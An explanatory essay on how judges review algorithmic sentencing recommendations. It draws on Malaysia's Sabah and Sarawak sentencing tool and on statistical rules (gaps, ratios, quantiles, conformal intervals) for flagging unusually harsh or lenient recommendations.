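# Human review of algorithmic sentencing recommendations that are too lenient or too harsh

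## How sentencing systems produce recommendations and who reviews them

In algorithmic sentencing, software helps a criminal court decide how to punish a person it has convicted. The software uses facts about the offence and the offender to produce a recommendation, which may be a single sentence, a range of sentences or a category of risk. Courts generally treat the recommendation as advice, and a judge or other official (the reviewer) must accept, change or reject it. Departing from the recommendation is called an override, which is harsh if the final sentence is higher than recommended and lenient if it is lower.

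The case for using sentencing software relies heavily on that human decision, because the reviewer is supposed to notice when a recommended sentence is far too long or far too short. To do that, the reviewer needs something to compare the recommendation with and needs to know which facts went into it. Whether the reviewer has either depends on the kind of software that produced the recommendation.

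### Grids, predictions and risk scores

The simplest sentencing systems apply written rules. A sentencing guideline grid, for example, is a table with the seriousness of the offence down one side and the offender's criminal record along the other. Each cell gives a range of sentences. A computer can apply the table with if/then instructions. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, an honours dissertation at the University of Otago in New Zealand, Mohd Nizam (2021) compares rule-based systems to tax software, in which a programmer writes that income below $20,000 is taxed at 15.5%. Anyone who disputes the result can trace it to the rule and the facts entered. But such rules are rigid; they work well where the law is clear in advance and nobody contests the facts, and sentencing often meets neither condition.

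Other systems use past cases instead of such a table to predict sentences. Their designers collect the facts of each case and the sentence the judge passed, and a program finds patterns linking the two, which it then applies to new cases. Mohd Nizam explains the method with the legal scholar Harry Surden's example of an email filter. The filter learns from thousands of messages that spam tends to contain words such as "free" and "Belarus", without being told to look for them or understanding what they mean. A sentencing model built this way will likewise learn whatever factors accompanied long sentences in the past, whether or not they were good reasons for those sentences.

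A risk score is a prediction about the offender's future, usually the chance of another offence, and the judge treats it as one consideration among several. Virginia's courts use such a score. The best-known dispute over one is *State v Loomis* (2016), in which Eric Loomis challenged his six-year sentence because the Wisconsin judge had relied on a tool whose maker kept its workings secret. Loomis argued that he could not contest the accuracy of a score he could not examine. A risk score does not specify a sentence, so the judge still has to decide what "high risk" means in months. The prediction can be checked against official records, which show at least roughly which offenders went on to commit new crimes, but no later event reveals whether ten months was the right sentence.

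Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text. A sentencing recommendation from one may not be based on any identifiable set of comparable cases, which would leave a reviewer with little to check it against. AI products are reaching courts partly through legal research. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Current and emerging uses of AI in courts and tribunals* describes a trial of LexisNexis and Westlaw products by the law library in Victoria, Australia, with a view to possible use by judges. In Malaysia, the professional body for lawyers issued a circular in July 2025 telling its members not to use AI tools to predict case outcomes, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Malaysia* (2026), a country profile from Oxford. Malaysian judges, however, have had a similar tool since 2020, which uses the older method of prediction from past cases.

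### The tool in Sabah and Sarawak

The judiciary of Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo, developed the tool with a company, Sarawak Information Systems, to discourage widely different sentences for similar offences. A magistrate in Kota Kinabalu first used it on 19 February 2020. The courts' AI committee told Mohd Nizam in an interview that the whole project, from finding the data to consulting lawyers and putting the software into service, took about six months.

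Accounts differ on which offences the tool covered. At the launch, The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020) listed drug possession under section 12(2) of the Dangerous Drugs Act 1952 and rape under section 376 of the Penal Code. The committee told Mohd Nizam in August 2021 that the tool handled only drug possession. In *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing*, the Chief Judge of Sabah and Sarawak, Abang Iskandar, told Liew that it covered drug possession in Sabah, and rape and sexual assault in Sarawak. He said the courts chose these offences because they had so much data on them.

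Abang Iskandar said the system used five inputs but listed six: employment status, age, marital status, nationality, gender and past acquittals. Past acquittals are a strange factor to weigh in sentencing, since an acquittal means that the court did not convict. The Blavatnik School's description of the version later used in Peninsular Malaysia lists prior criminal record instead, and adds the quantity of drugs. For rape cases, one input was whether the victim had suffered psychological distress. Sanghvi, See and colleagues (2022) point out in *Digitalisation of Judiciary in Malaysia* that the only possible answers were yes and no, so a magistrate would have entered the same answer for lasting trauma as for a few weeks of distress.

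The software was trained on cases decided between 2014 and 2019. The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy think-tank, said in a 2020 report on the tool that five years of data was rather limited compared with the databases other countries use (Thomson Reuters Foundation, 2022). Sarawak Information Systems had removed race from the variables to reduce bias. The institute called such steps valuable but said they did not make the system perfect. Nationality remained, at least on the Chief Judge's list of variables, and a model can infer a good deal about a missing variable from those that remain.

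Outsiders could not test any of this. Before the tool came into use, Abang Iskandar's predecessor, David Wong, promised that the courts would disclose the algorithm. The Sun's *AI apps to assists judges in giving out prison sentences* (2020) reported the promise, which he made when he opened the courts' 2020 legislative year. In August 2021 the committee told Mohd Nizam that the algorithm was still confidential, though the judiciary hoped to own the model in future so that defendants could see how it worked.

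The magistrate who runs the tool also reviews its recommendation. She enters the facts, reads the recommendation and passes the sentence, and a higher court looks at the result only if someone appeals. The committee told Mohd Nizam that it had identified in advance the factors lawyers most often plead for the offence, and that judges might depart from the recommendation where a factor mattered that the system had no field for. Gempak's *Malaysian judiciary makes history* reported that Hamid Ismail, who represented the accused in the first two cases, objected that the tool might affect the court's thinking, and that the magistrate replied that it would aid her decision. Two years later, BusinessLIVE's *Robojudges push alarm buttons in Malaysia* (2022) reported the objection that sentences vary with the times and with public opinion, and that AI cannot replace human judges.

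Four cases show what reviewers did with recommendations. The Blavatnik School describes three of them, and the 0.16-gram case comes from Gempak's report.

| Case | Offence | Recommendation | Sentence imposed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Denis v Public Prosecutor*, Kota Kinabalu, 2020 | Possession of 0.01 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 12 months | High Court reduced the sentence and gave no reasons |
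| Second case, Kota Kinabalu, 2020 | Possession of 0.16 g of methamphetamine | 9 months | 9 months | None reported |
| Magistrate's court, Kuala Lumpur, 2021 | Voluntarily causing hurt | Fine of RM800 to RM1,000 | Fine of RM1,800 | None reported |
| High Court, Sandakan, 2025 | Possession of 0.07 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 10 months | High Court upheld the sentence |

In the Sandakan appeal, the offender argued that the recommended ten months was excessive. The High Court hardly considered the quality of the recommendation. It upheld the sentence because it found that the magistrate had applied the right principles and considered the relevant factors.

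Four cases are too few to show how often magistrates agree with the tool. Commentators usually cite an analysis by the Khazanah Research Institute, which found that judges in Sabah and Sarawak followed the recommendation in about a third of the cases studied. SoyaCincau's *AI is already being tested in Malaysian courts* (2022) adds that some judges went lower than the recommendation and others went higher. The number of cases studied is unconfirmed, so the rate is only a rough indication.

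Even a precise override rate would be easy to misread. Overrides in two thirds of cases suggest that these judges were not rubber-stamping, that is, approving recommendations without an examination that could have led to a different result. But a judge who agrees with the tool may have reached the same number independently, and one who departs from it may have started from its number and moved a little. The twelve-month sentence in *Denis* counts as a departure, but nobody can tell from it what the magistrate would have imposed without seeing a recommendation. The rate also doesn't measure whether the departures made the sentences better.

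In July 2021 the Chief Registrar of the Federal Court announced that the tool would be extended to the lower courts of Peninsular Malaysia in three phases. According to Sanghvi and colleagues, it would cover 20 offences at first (eight under the Penal Code, eight under the Road Transport Act and four under the Dangerous Drugs Act), another 30 from August, and the remaining offences recorded in the courts' electronic system between January and April 2022. The rollout seems to have taken longer than planned, because the University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025) still described a gradual introduction in June 2025.

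According to the Blavatnik School, the peninsular version derives its recommended range from cases that the Sabah and Sarawak courts decided. Those courts had chosen drug possession and rape because data on them were plentiful, and the expansion added traffic offences and many others. If there are fewer data on the newer offences, the recommendations will be less reliable where magistrates also have less experience of the tool. A magistrate in Kuala Lumpur is also comparing an offender with people whom courts in Borneo sentenced under the same statutes but perhaps with different local practices. As of July 2026, the Blavatnik School found no rules specific to AI in Malaysian criminal proceedings and no mandatory or systematic training for the judges who use it. The government expected to introduce a general AI governance bill later in the year, but its public documents did not cover criminal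 procedure.

### Too harsh compared with what?

People who call a recommendation too harsh may have any of three comparisons in mind.

A recommendation can be judged too harsh by comparing it with past practice, the law or the just sentence. Compared with past practice, it is too harsh if it lies well above what courts have given similar offenders. Software can make this comparison most easily, because a predictive tool already draws its recommendations from a set of past cases, called a reference set. In law, Parliament sets a maximum for each offence, and guidelines or guideline judgments may set a narrower range within it. A recommendation above the limit is too harsh whatever other courts have done. The just sentence is the punishment that the offender deserves or that the purposes of punishment justify. Most people have this standard in mind when they call a sentence too harsh, but there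 is no record of just sentences to compare a recommendation with.

The *Denis* case shows how differently a sentence can be judged by past practice, by law and by justice. By past practice, as the tool summarised it, ten months was ordinary and the magistrate's twelve months was a fifth too long. Nothing reported about the case suggests that either sentence exceeded the magistrate's legal powers. The magistrate thought ten months too lenient to be just, because she wanted to send "a clear message" to offenders and would-be offenders. The High Court then found twelve months too much. It gave no reasons, so its decision could mean that the sentence was out of line with other cases, that deterrence did not justify the extra two months, or something else.

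The magistrate's reason does not fit the courts' own account of when to depart from a recommendation. Both the AI committee and the Chief Judge described overrides as a response to something particular about the case that the software had missed, but the need to deter would-be offenders applies to every possession case in Kota Kinabalu. The judges whose sentences trained the tool presumably considered deterrence too. If they did, the recommended ten months already included something for it, and the magistrate added it a second time. Otherwise, she was disagreeing with a whole body of past sentences. She was entitled to do that, but the override then had little to do with defects in the software.

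Past sentencing practice can also look inconsistent. On the same day, the tool recommended ten months for 0.01 grams of methamphetamine and nine months for 0.16 grams, sixteen times as much. Differences in the two offenders' circumstances may explain this, but a magistrate who sees only the number of months cannot tell whether they do.

### Can anyone say which system is better?

To judge whether a sentencing system performs well, a court needs a criterion that is both defensible and usable, which is hard to find. One usable criterion is agreement with past sentences. Mohd Nizam adopts it, calling a system accurate if it generates sentences similar to those of human judges. But if a country's courts have punished drug possession twice as heavily as they should, a system that reproduces their sentences exactly would be rated perfectly accurate. A court could also check whether recommendations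 fall within the lawful range, but that range is far too wide to separate a good system from a mediocre one. The right criterion is whether the recommended sentence is just, but theories of punishment disagree about which sentences are just. Someone who believes in retribution and someone who believes in deterrence will want different sentences for the same theft. Even retributivists, who agree that punishment should be proportionate to the crime, have no settled scale for converting wrongdoing into months in prison.

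Suppose everyone knew the just sentence in each of ten cases. One system is a month too harsh in every case, and another is exactly right in nine but ten months too harsh in the tenth. Their total error is the same, so a court choosing between them has to decide whether one grave injustice is worse than ten small ones. It would also have to decide whether a month too many is worse than a month too few, and computer science can't answer either question.

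Sentencing systems need a criterion for when a recommendation is too lenient or too harsh, even if a judge makes the final decision. Whoever chose the system needed one before any judge saw its output. Judges need one too, because they cannot follow an instruction to depart from bad recommendations without some idea of what makes them bad. And if recommendations move judges' sentences even slightly towards them, a system designed around the wrong criterion does harm through judges who never accept its exact recommendation.

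In a 2018 article summarised by Mohd Nizam, the legal theorist Vincent Chiao proposes that a sentencing algorithm should predict what a typical judge in the jurisdiction would regard as proportionate on the given facts, rather than attempt moral reasoning. The court first builds a large collection of past sentences. A judge with a new case enters the relevant factors, and the system returns a predicted sentence and a range extending one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, either side of the average. The judge may depart from this recommendation if the case is highly unusual, but must explain how it is unusual. Chiao includes this requirement to prevent rubber-stamping. Large departures are added to the data so that later predictions keep up with judicial opinion.

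A system that learns from judges' past decisions does not need to be given a theory of punishment, because those decisions already reflect the judges' own theory or theories. Mohd Nizam argues that such a system should be compared with courts as they are, since it may still improve on them even if it is imperfect. One explanation for uneven sentencing, which she takes from the philosopher Jesper Ryberg, is that judges do not know what sentences their colleagues have passed. If so, showing them those sentences would bring sentencing closer together. Chiao makes a similar comparison about transparency, observing that the reasons people give for their decisions are often not the real ones, so an opaque algorithm should be compared with judges whose reasoning is also opaque.

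The algorithm may even come closer than a single judge to the just sentence. Suppose each judge's sentence differs from the just one for two reasons: a bias *b* that all judges share, and individual variation, with standard deviation *s*, that makes some judges more severe than others. A single judge's squared error is then *b*² + *s*² on average. If a system instead recommends the average sentence given by *n* independent judges in truly similar cases, its recommendation doesn't depend on which judge is sitting, and its squared error averages *b*² + *s*²/*n*. With a shared bias of two months, a standard deviation of four months and a hundred past cases, the typical error (the square root of that figure) falls from about 4.5 months to about 2.

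Averaging does not reduce the *b*² in the same formula, however many cases the system learns from, so a court system that leans towards severity will get very consistently severe recommendations. The calculation also assumes that the past cases are similar, which in Malaysia means similar in the half-dozen or so respects that the software records. If the important fact is one that the software does not record, the system makes an error that a judge who heard the evidence may avoid. Mohd Nizam is broadly in favour of such systems, mainly because of their efficiency, but has similar doubts about consistency. She worries that convergence might reduce attention to the individual. She would begin with common, low-level matters such as traffic offences, at the stage where a court indicates what sentence would follow a guilty plea.

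I doubt that data alone could settle the dispute, because we don't know the size of *b* for the same reason that we don't know the just sentence.

### Outliers and disagreements

Because justice is hard to measure, practical checks on recommendations tend to measure distance from past cases instead. A recommendation far from its reference set is an outlier. The court or the software's designer sets a threshold distance, and any recommendation beyond it is flagged for closer review. The flag shows only that the recommendation is unusual, and it may still be just.

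Outlying recommendations are easy to confuse with outlying human sentences and with disagreements between judge and system. In an invented possession case, similar offenders have received between eight and twelve months, but the magistrate mistypes the quantity of the drug and the software recommends thirty. That recommendation is an outlier. A magistrate who spots the mistake and imposes ten months is right to disagree with the system. If the magistrate approves the thirty months instead, there is no disagreement, so a check that looks only for disagreement would miss the worse outcome.

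The magistrate's sentence can also be the outlier, as when the software recommends an ordinary ten months and the magistrate imposes thirty. Deviation alerts in Chinese courts are meant for this situation. They warn a judge whose draft sentence differs from the one a system predicts. *Denis* was a different kind of disagreement, between ten months and twelve, and quite possibly neither figure was far from the sentences other courts had given.

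A recommendation close to past sentences can also be badly wrong. Suppose that the offender in the invented case carried the drug because someone had threatened his family, and that the software has no field for threats. It returns ten months, which is in the middle of the reference set and so triggers no flag. A system that predicts sentences from past cases will usually recommend something near the middle, because it is built to match typical past practice. Its outliers will tend to come from typing errors, thin data or faults in the model. A magistrate who knows about the threat can still correct the ten months, but no flag will prompt her to.

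## Statistical tests for an unusually harsh or lenient recommendation

To flag outliers, a court needs a rule for deciding whether a recommendation is too far from the reference set. Several rules exist, and a recommendation that is an outlier under one may not be one under another. In an invented example, a system recommends *r* months for an offender, and the median sentence in comparable past cases, *m*, is 24 months.

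### Gaps, ratios, quantiles and intervals

The simplest rule flags a recommendation that lies more than a fixed number of months, *g*, from the median:

|*r* − *m*| > *g*

If the usual sentence is 24 months and the gap is 20 months, the rule flags any recommendation above 44 months or below 4. A recommendation of 10 months passes, although it is less than half the usual sentence. A single gap also cannot suit every offence. Twenty months is a modest difference when the usual sentence is 15 years, but when the usual sentence is three months, a 20-month gap can never flag a recommendation as too lenient.

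A ratio rule measures the distance proportionally. It flags a recommendation more than *k* times the median, or less than the median divided by *k*. In logarithms, which make doubling and halving equal distances, the rule is:

|ln(*r*/*m*)| > ln *k*

If *k* is 2, the limits are 48 months and 12 months, so the rule flags the 10-month recommendation. But the rule is too sensitive for very short sentences. If the usual sentence is one month, it flags a three-month recommendation, which adds only two months. A court could require both a twofold difference and a gap of, say, six months, but it would then have to justify two numbers instead of one.

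Ratios also require a figure in months for every penalty. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which tests language models for judicial fairness, follows an earlier Chinese study in counting life imprisonment and suspended death sentences as 400 months and immediate death sentences as 600. This scale may be adequate for finding average effects across many cases, but it would be alarming as the basis for a threshold. Because 600 is only one and a half times 400, a twofold rule would not flag a recommendation of immediate execution even if every comparable offender had received life imprisonment.

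Neither rule considers how much comparable sentences vary. If nearly all of them lie between 22 and 26 months, a recommendation of 40 is extraordinary, but if they range from 6 to 60 it is nothing special. A conditional quantile rule takes the spread into account. Let *Q*₉₀(*x*) be the sentence that 90% of offenders with recorded facts *x* fall below, and *Q*₁₀(*x*) the sentence that 10% fall below. The rule flags a recommendation if:

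*r* > *Q*₉₀(*x*) or *r* < *Q*₁₀(*x*)

The fourth kind of rule uses a prediction interval, a range that should contain the sentence in a new case with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Selection and Aggregation of Conformal Prediction Sets* (2021) gives the length of a prison sentence as an example of a prediction that needs one. The older way to calculate an interval assumes that sentences follow a particular distribution, such as the normal bell curve, but conformal prediction doesn't need that assumption.

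Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a simple version called split conformal prediction. A statistician divides the past cases into two groups and uses the first to fit any model that predicts a sentence, *μ*(*x*). For each of the *n*₁ cases in the second group, the statistician calculates how many months the prediction missed by, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. For a coverage of 1 − *α*, the margin *q* is the error in position (1 − *α*)(*n*₁ + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases and 90% coverage, that is the 90th smallest error. The rule flags a recommendation if it lies outside:

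*μ*(*x*) − *q* to *μ*(*x*) + *q*

On average, at least 90% of new sentences will fall inside the interval however poor the model is, because a poor model produces a wide interval. This guarantee requires new cases to be exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means they come from the same mix of cases and the same sentencing practice.

To compare the rules, suppose that a tenth of the comparable sentences in the example are below 11 months and a tenth are above 50.

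| Rule | Flags as too harsh | Flags as too lenient | Catches 10 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed gap of 20 months | Above 44 | Below 4 | No |
| Twofold ratio | Above 48 | Below 12 | Yes |
| 10th and 90th percentiles | Above 50 | Below 11 | Yes |
| 90% split conformal interval around 24 months | Above 50 | Never | No |

The conformal interval never flags leniency here because its margin is 26 months in both directions, which puts the lower limit at minus two months. *Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates* (2026) notes that the method generally produces intervals of constant width, so every offender here gets the same margin. The rule is therefore a fixed gap, though with a better reason for its size. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano et al., 2019) addresses this by starting from two estimated quantiles instead of a single prediction. The method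 measures how far past sentences fell outside the range between those quantiles, then moves both ends by the margin needed to reach the chosen coverage. The resulting interval is wide for offences with varied sentences and narrow for the rest.

A 90% guarantee holds only on average across cases. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. A sentencing interval could fail a small group of offenders in the same way. Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee coverage for each individual unless its intervals are infinitely long on average. Barber and colleagues also proved that, for a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population, a method can do essentially no better than give everyone a 99.5% interval. Such an interval would usually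 be too wide to flag many recommendations.

A recommendation that is a risk category cannot be measured in months. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) uses sets of categories instead. With two possible outcomes, such as reoffending and not reoffending, the set may contain one, both or neither. If it contains both, the data cannot rule out either, and a court might reasonably send a confident "high risk" label to a reviewer.

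### Long sentences in the US federal courts

Meyer, Horowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Flipping the Script on Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, tried a quantile rule on sentences that judges had passed. Most risk scores estimate the danger that a defendant poses to the public, but Meyer and colleagues wanted to estimate the risk that a court would give a defendant an unusually long sentence. The same calculation would work on an algorithm's recommendations.

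The study used 57,080 federal sentences from 2016 and 2017 and divided the recorded facts into legally relevant and legally irrelevant ones. The relevant facts included the defendant's criminal history, the charges, the guideline range and the adjustments used to calculate it, and any statutory minimum or maximum. The irrelevant facts included the defendant's race, age, gender, citizenship and education, the judge's characteristics, and the location of the court. They also included whether there was a plea agreement, a classification some judges would dispute.

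Very few defendants share exactly the same relevant facts, so Meyer and colleagues could not simply line up identical cases and find the longest tenth. They fitted a model made of many decision trees, which estimates both the average sentence to expect on the relevant facts, *f*(*x*), and the standard deviation around it, *s*(*x*). If sentences vary around that average in a bell curve, 90% of them fall below:

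*f*(*x*) + 1.28 *s*(*x*)

Meyer and colleagues labelled any sentence above this limit "especially lengthy". (Their printed formula has Φ⁻¹(*α*) in place of 1.28. With *α* at 0.1 that would be −1.28 and would flag most sentences, but their description in words fits Φ⁻¹(1 − *α*).)

Estimating the spread separately for each case greatly changes which sentences the rule flags. Suppose two defendants both have an expected sentence of 24 months, with a standard deviation of 10 months for one and 25 for the other. Their limits are about 37 and 56 months, so the rule flags a 45-month sentence for the first defendant but not a 50-month sentence for the second. Meyer and colleagues found pairs like this in their results. They also found that the model missed by 100 months only where it had predicted a long sentence. Had they used the same standard deviation for everyone, they would have flagged far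 too many cases with long predicted sentences and none with short ones. In their example, this would miss a defendant who gets five years when everyone else with the same relevant facts got one month.

Meyer and colleagues trained the model on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. The relevant facts accounted for about 89% of the variation in sentences in the test data. The model flagged about 6% of sentences instead of the intended 10%, which they attributed to a slight overestimate of the spread. Some flagged sentences were within or below the guideline range, so a check against the range alone would have missed them.

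A second model then predicted the flags from the legally irrelevant facts alone. Given a random flagged sentence and a random unflagged one, it ranked the flagged one higher 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Defendants in the top fifth of predicted risk were about four times as likely to receive an especially lengthy sentence as those in the bottom fifth. The accuracy barely changed when Meyer and colleagues flagged the top 25% instead of the top 10%. These results suggest that legally irrelevant facts are linked to unusually long sentences, but relevant facts missing from the data may explain part of this link.

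Plea bargains settled 97% of federal cases in 2016, but the data contain almost nothing about the bargaining. The data also omit some of what judges hear in court and have no cases from some jurisdictions. Meyer and colleagues capped all sentences at 540 months and counted life sentences as 540 months, which probably explains why they flagged more sentences at the top of the scale.

None of the validation could show that a flagged sentence was unjust. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no undisputed "ground truth" about which sentences are unjust, and that their definition assumes all but the most extreme sentences are reasonable. If every federal sentence doubled and they refitted the model, the average and standard deviation would also double and, apart from the effect of the cap, the rule would flag the same people.

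### Why leniency is harder to detect

Meyer and colleagues looked only for unusually long sentences. The equivalent rule for short sentences would flag a recommendation below *f*(*x*) − 1.28 *s*(*x*), but this limit is often negative. If the expected sentence is 12 months and the standard deviation is 10, the limit is −0.8 months, and no sentence can fall below it. The same happens whenever the standard deviation is more than about 78% of the expected sentence, which can easily occur when some offenders go to prison and others don't.

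Taking the 10th percentile directly from past cases avoids negative limits, but fines, community sentences and other non-custodial penalties all count as zero months. If 15% of comparable offenders avoided prison, the 10th percentile is zero and the rule cannot flag any recommendation as lenient. Zeros also cause problems when sentences are compared by ratio, because zero has no logarithm. Adding a constant to every sentence allows the calculation, but the result then depends heavily on the constant. No prison and 24 months differ by a factor of 25 if one month is added, but only by a factor of three if twelve months are added.

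A better test considers whether an offender goes to prison separately from how long the prison term is. It first estimates the probability that an offender with the same recorded facts would avoid prison, and flags a non-custodial recommendation if that probability is low, perhaps under 5%. If the recommendation is prison, the test applies a ratio or quantile rule to its length, using only cases that ended in prison. This test still doesn't distinguish a small fine from a demanding community sentence.

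Mandatory minimums cut off the lower tail of the distribution of past sentences. If the law requires at least 60 months, many sentences will be exactly 60, and the 10th percentile may be 60 too. A recommendation of 60 months then can't be a lenient outlier. A recommendation of 50 may be unlawful, but a court can check that against the statute without a statistical test. Past sentences don't show how many judges would have gone below 60 if they could, so they are a poor guide to what judges consider too lenient.

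### Unusual offences and unusual judges

The rules so far pick out individual cases. Two Chinese studies used similar calculations to find offences and judges that deserve attention.

*Research on Artificial Intelligence Assisted Judge Decision-Making* covered 460,486 criminal judgments from 2018 on 62 charges. Its researchers trained neural networks to predict the sentence from two passages of each judgment, the one setting out the facts found at trial and the one giving the court's view of the case. They then calculated a heterogeneity index for each offence:

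median absolute residual ÷ median sentence

The index for each offence is the median absolute residual divided by the median sentence, where the residual is the difference between the predicted and actual sentence. An offence with a median sentence of 24 months and a median absolute residual of 6 months has an index of 0.25. Dividing by the median sentence allows a fair comparison between minor and serious offences. The three offences with the highest index were producing or distributing obscene material for profit, harbouring offenders, and misappropriating funds.

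A high score might mean that judges are inconsistent, or that the model has failed to learn something they properly consider. When the researchers looked more closely at misappropriation, they found that sentences increased with the amount taken and decreased if the defendant confessed, as expected, but the result for spending the money on business activities was anomalous. They also asked legal experts to examine two judgments flagged by the method. Two cases are too few to establish how often a large residual marks a real mistake, and the index cannot flag an individual recommendation. At most, a court could treat a high score as a warning that its software is a weak guide for a particular offence.

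Wu Yuhao (2021), in *Boundary of Discretion in Sentencing*, compared judges with one another. The sample contained 47,655 sentences from Beijing's basic-level courts between 2014 and 2020, for theft, fraud, intentional injury, robbery and traffic offences, and 340 presiding judges. Wu first calculated how much of the variation lay between judges:

between-judge variance ÷ (between-judge variance + within-judge variance)

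For theft, the judge's identity explained 18.08 ÷ (18.08 + 214.20), or 7.8%, of the variance. Across the five offences, the share ranged from 5.3% for traffic offences to 11.3% for intentional injury. Wu suggests that injury cases leave more to the judge because they often involve family quarrels, provocation and other circumstances with no objective scale.

These percentages are shares of the variance in sentences, not percentages of the sentence itself. Wu illustrates a 10% share with a three-year sentence that moves by about four months depending on the judge, which treats the share as a percentage of the sentence. The between-judge variance for injury was 23.14, so the standard deviation between judges was about 4.8 months. A defendant could therefore expect nearly ten months more from a judge one standard deviation above the average than from a judge one below it.

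Wu then estimated how far each judge's sentences departed from the collective average after controlling for the recorded facts, and converted the result into a standard score:

*z* = (judge's deviation − mean deviation of all judges) ÷ standard deviation of those deviations

Depending on the offence, between 6% and 9% of judges were outliers at a threshold of two standard deviations, and between 22% and 28% at a threshold of one. Of the 340 judges, 73 crossed the lower threshold for at least two offences, and 7 were unusually severe for at least three. A judge who is severe only on theft may just view theft differently, but severity across several offences suggests a harsher approach to punishment in general.

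A standard score always makes some judge look extreme, however small the differences between judges are. The scores are also noisy, because judges in the robbery sample had only about 11 cases each and sentences within a judge's caseload had a standard deviation of about 37 months. Chance would typically shift a judge's average by about 11 months, roughly as much as the real differences between judges, and would shift some averages by much more. Controlling for the facts of each robbery reduces this noise, but some judges who look severe may just have had a run of serious cases.

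Wu included only offenders who received fixed-term imprisonment, so the method cannot detect judges who show leniency by choosing a lighter kind of penalty. The presiding judge also may not have decided the sentence alone, since colleagues on the panel and superiors can influence it. Wu therefore recommends interviews and further investigation before anyone concludes that a judge has erred.

A court could run the same calculation on its sentencing software, treating it as a 341st judge. The software's deviation would probably be close to zero, because its designers trained it to reproduce the judges' average.

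### A model that can never be an outlier

If a system recommends the median of its reference set, the recommendation always passes all four tests, however strict the thresholds. The gap between the recommendation and the median is zero months, and the ratio is one. The median also lies between the 10th and 90th percentiles by definition. If the prediction interval is built around the same model, the recommendation is at its centre.

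Real systems do not reproduce the median perfectly, so a test against the reference set can still reveal thin data or a programming fault. It may miss typing errors, though. In the earlier example of a magistrate who mistyped the quantity of a drug, the recommended thirty months was an outlier among sentences for the true quantity. But if the check takes its facts from the same mistyped form, it will compare the offender with much bigger dealers, and thirty months will look ordinary.

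The most serious problem is with exceptional defendants. A judge who knew that the offender in the earlier example carried drugs under threat might have thought three months enough, instead of the recommended ten. But the test compares him with people who have the same recorded facts, most of whom were not threatened.

Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, provide some evidence of how much a database can miss, although they studied bail and not sentencing. They took 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For each magistrate, they collected every simple decision tree that predicted the decisions about as well as the best one did. Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of decisions contradicted all of these trees. They then read the records for a sample of these unexplained decisions. Every one involved an error in the data,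 charges from outside the county that the data omitted, or details of the case that the magistrate had mentioned but the database omitted.

They could find these cases only because the magistrates had already decided them. A system trained on the same data and used to make a recommendation beforehand would have had no indication that anything was missing.

### Comparisons from outside the reference set

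One alternative is to use an independent second model. Jing and Wang (2026), in *A Sentencing Normativity Prediction Method Based on Multi-Source Knowledge Aggregation*, built a model that uses similar cases and the text of the criminal law to classify a sentence as disproportionately light, reasonable or disproportionately heavy. *Judicial Sentencing Prediction Based on Hybrid Models and Two-Stage Learning Algorithms* (2025) combines a model of the legal steps in sentencing with a neural network. Either model could serve as a check on a system that uses only past cases.

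The second opinion is less useful if the two models make the same mistakes. If each model's errors have standard deviation *σ* and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the difference between their recommendations has standard deviation *σ*√(2(1 − *ρ*)). When *σ* is four months and the errors are uncorrelated, the models typically differ by about 5.7 months. With a correlation of 0.9 they differ by only about 1.8 months, so they will often agree while both are wrong. Two models that are trained on the same court's sentences and have no field for threats will make the same error about the threatened courier.

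Some models, such as the networks in the 460,486-judgment study, take the text of a judgment as input instead of a form, so they could use facts that no form has a field for. Because the judge has to write the judgment first, such a model can audit past sentences but is of little use for checking a recommendation before the judge decides.

The guideline range does not change whenever judges become more severe, so it can expose a system that has learned to recommend sentences well above it. However, federal judges in Meyer and colleagues' data often sentenced outside the range, and many of those sentences were not unusual for the facts. Flagging every recommendation outside the range would therefore catch many ordinary ones and take up reviewers' time. The range also depends on the recorded facts, so an unrecorded threat does not change it.

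A test for unfamiliar inputs examines the offender's recorded facts instead of the recommended sentence. It might flag a case if fewer than twenty past cases closely resemble it. That could catch a wildly mistyped quantity or a type of offence with few past cases, as may be true of the offences added when Malaysia extended its tool. The system could also withhold its recommendation in such cases. Statisticians call this selective prediction, and *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) cites a first systematic study of it for predicting the outcomes of legal cases. This test would also miss the threatened courier, because his recorded facts resemble those of hundreds of others.

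A judge's provisional sentence is the only one of the four remedies that can draw on everything the judge heard in court. The judge writes down a sentence, *p*, before seeing the recommendation, *r*, and the system flags the case if |ln(*r*/*p*)| exceeds the threshold. If the judge writes three months for the courier and the software recommends ten, even a threefold rule flags the difference. However, the judge has to decide every sentence unaided first, so the software saves much less time than it was supposed to.

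A provisional sentence also reflects the judge's own habits. When Manchanda and colleagues compared similar bail cases, the same magistrate reached the same outcome about 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed about 55% of the time. In Beijing, a severe judge would regularly disagree with a system trained on the collective average. A flag in such a court may therefore reflect the judge's severity, a fault in the recommendation or a fact that only the judge knows, and someone has to work out which. Showing reviewers a range may not help them much with this. *Calibrated Trust* cites a warning from one study that prediction sets do not automatically improve reviewers' decisions, and another study in which they improved accuracy.

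### Small and biased reference sets

Even a well-chosen test depends on having enough comparable cases. Suppose a court has 30 and wants to flag recommendations above the 90th percentile. In a random sample of *n* cases, the share lying below the true 90th percentile has a standard error of:

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ *n*)

With 30 cases, the standard error of the share of sentences below the true 90th percentile is about 5.5 percentage points. A threshold set at the sample's 90th percentile may therefore be closer to the true 84th or 95th percentile. Its position depends largely on three or four long sentences. With 300 cases, the standard error drops to about 1.7 points, but a court usually has to include less similar cases to find that many.

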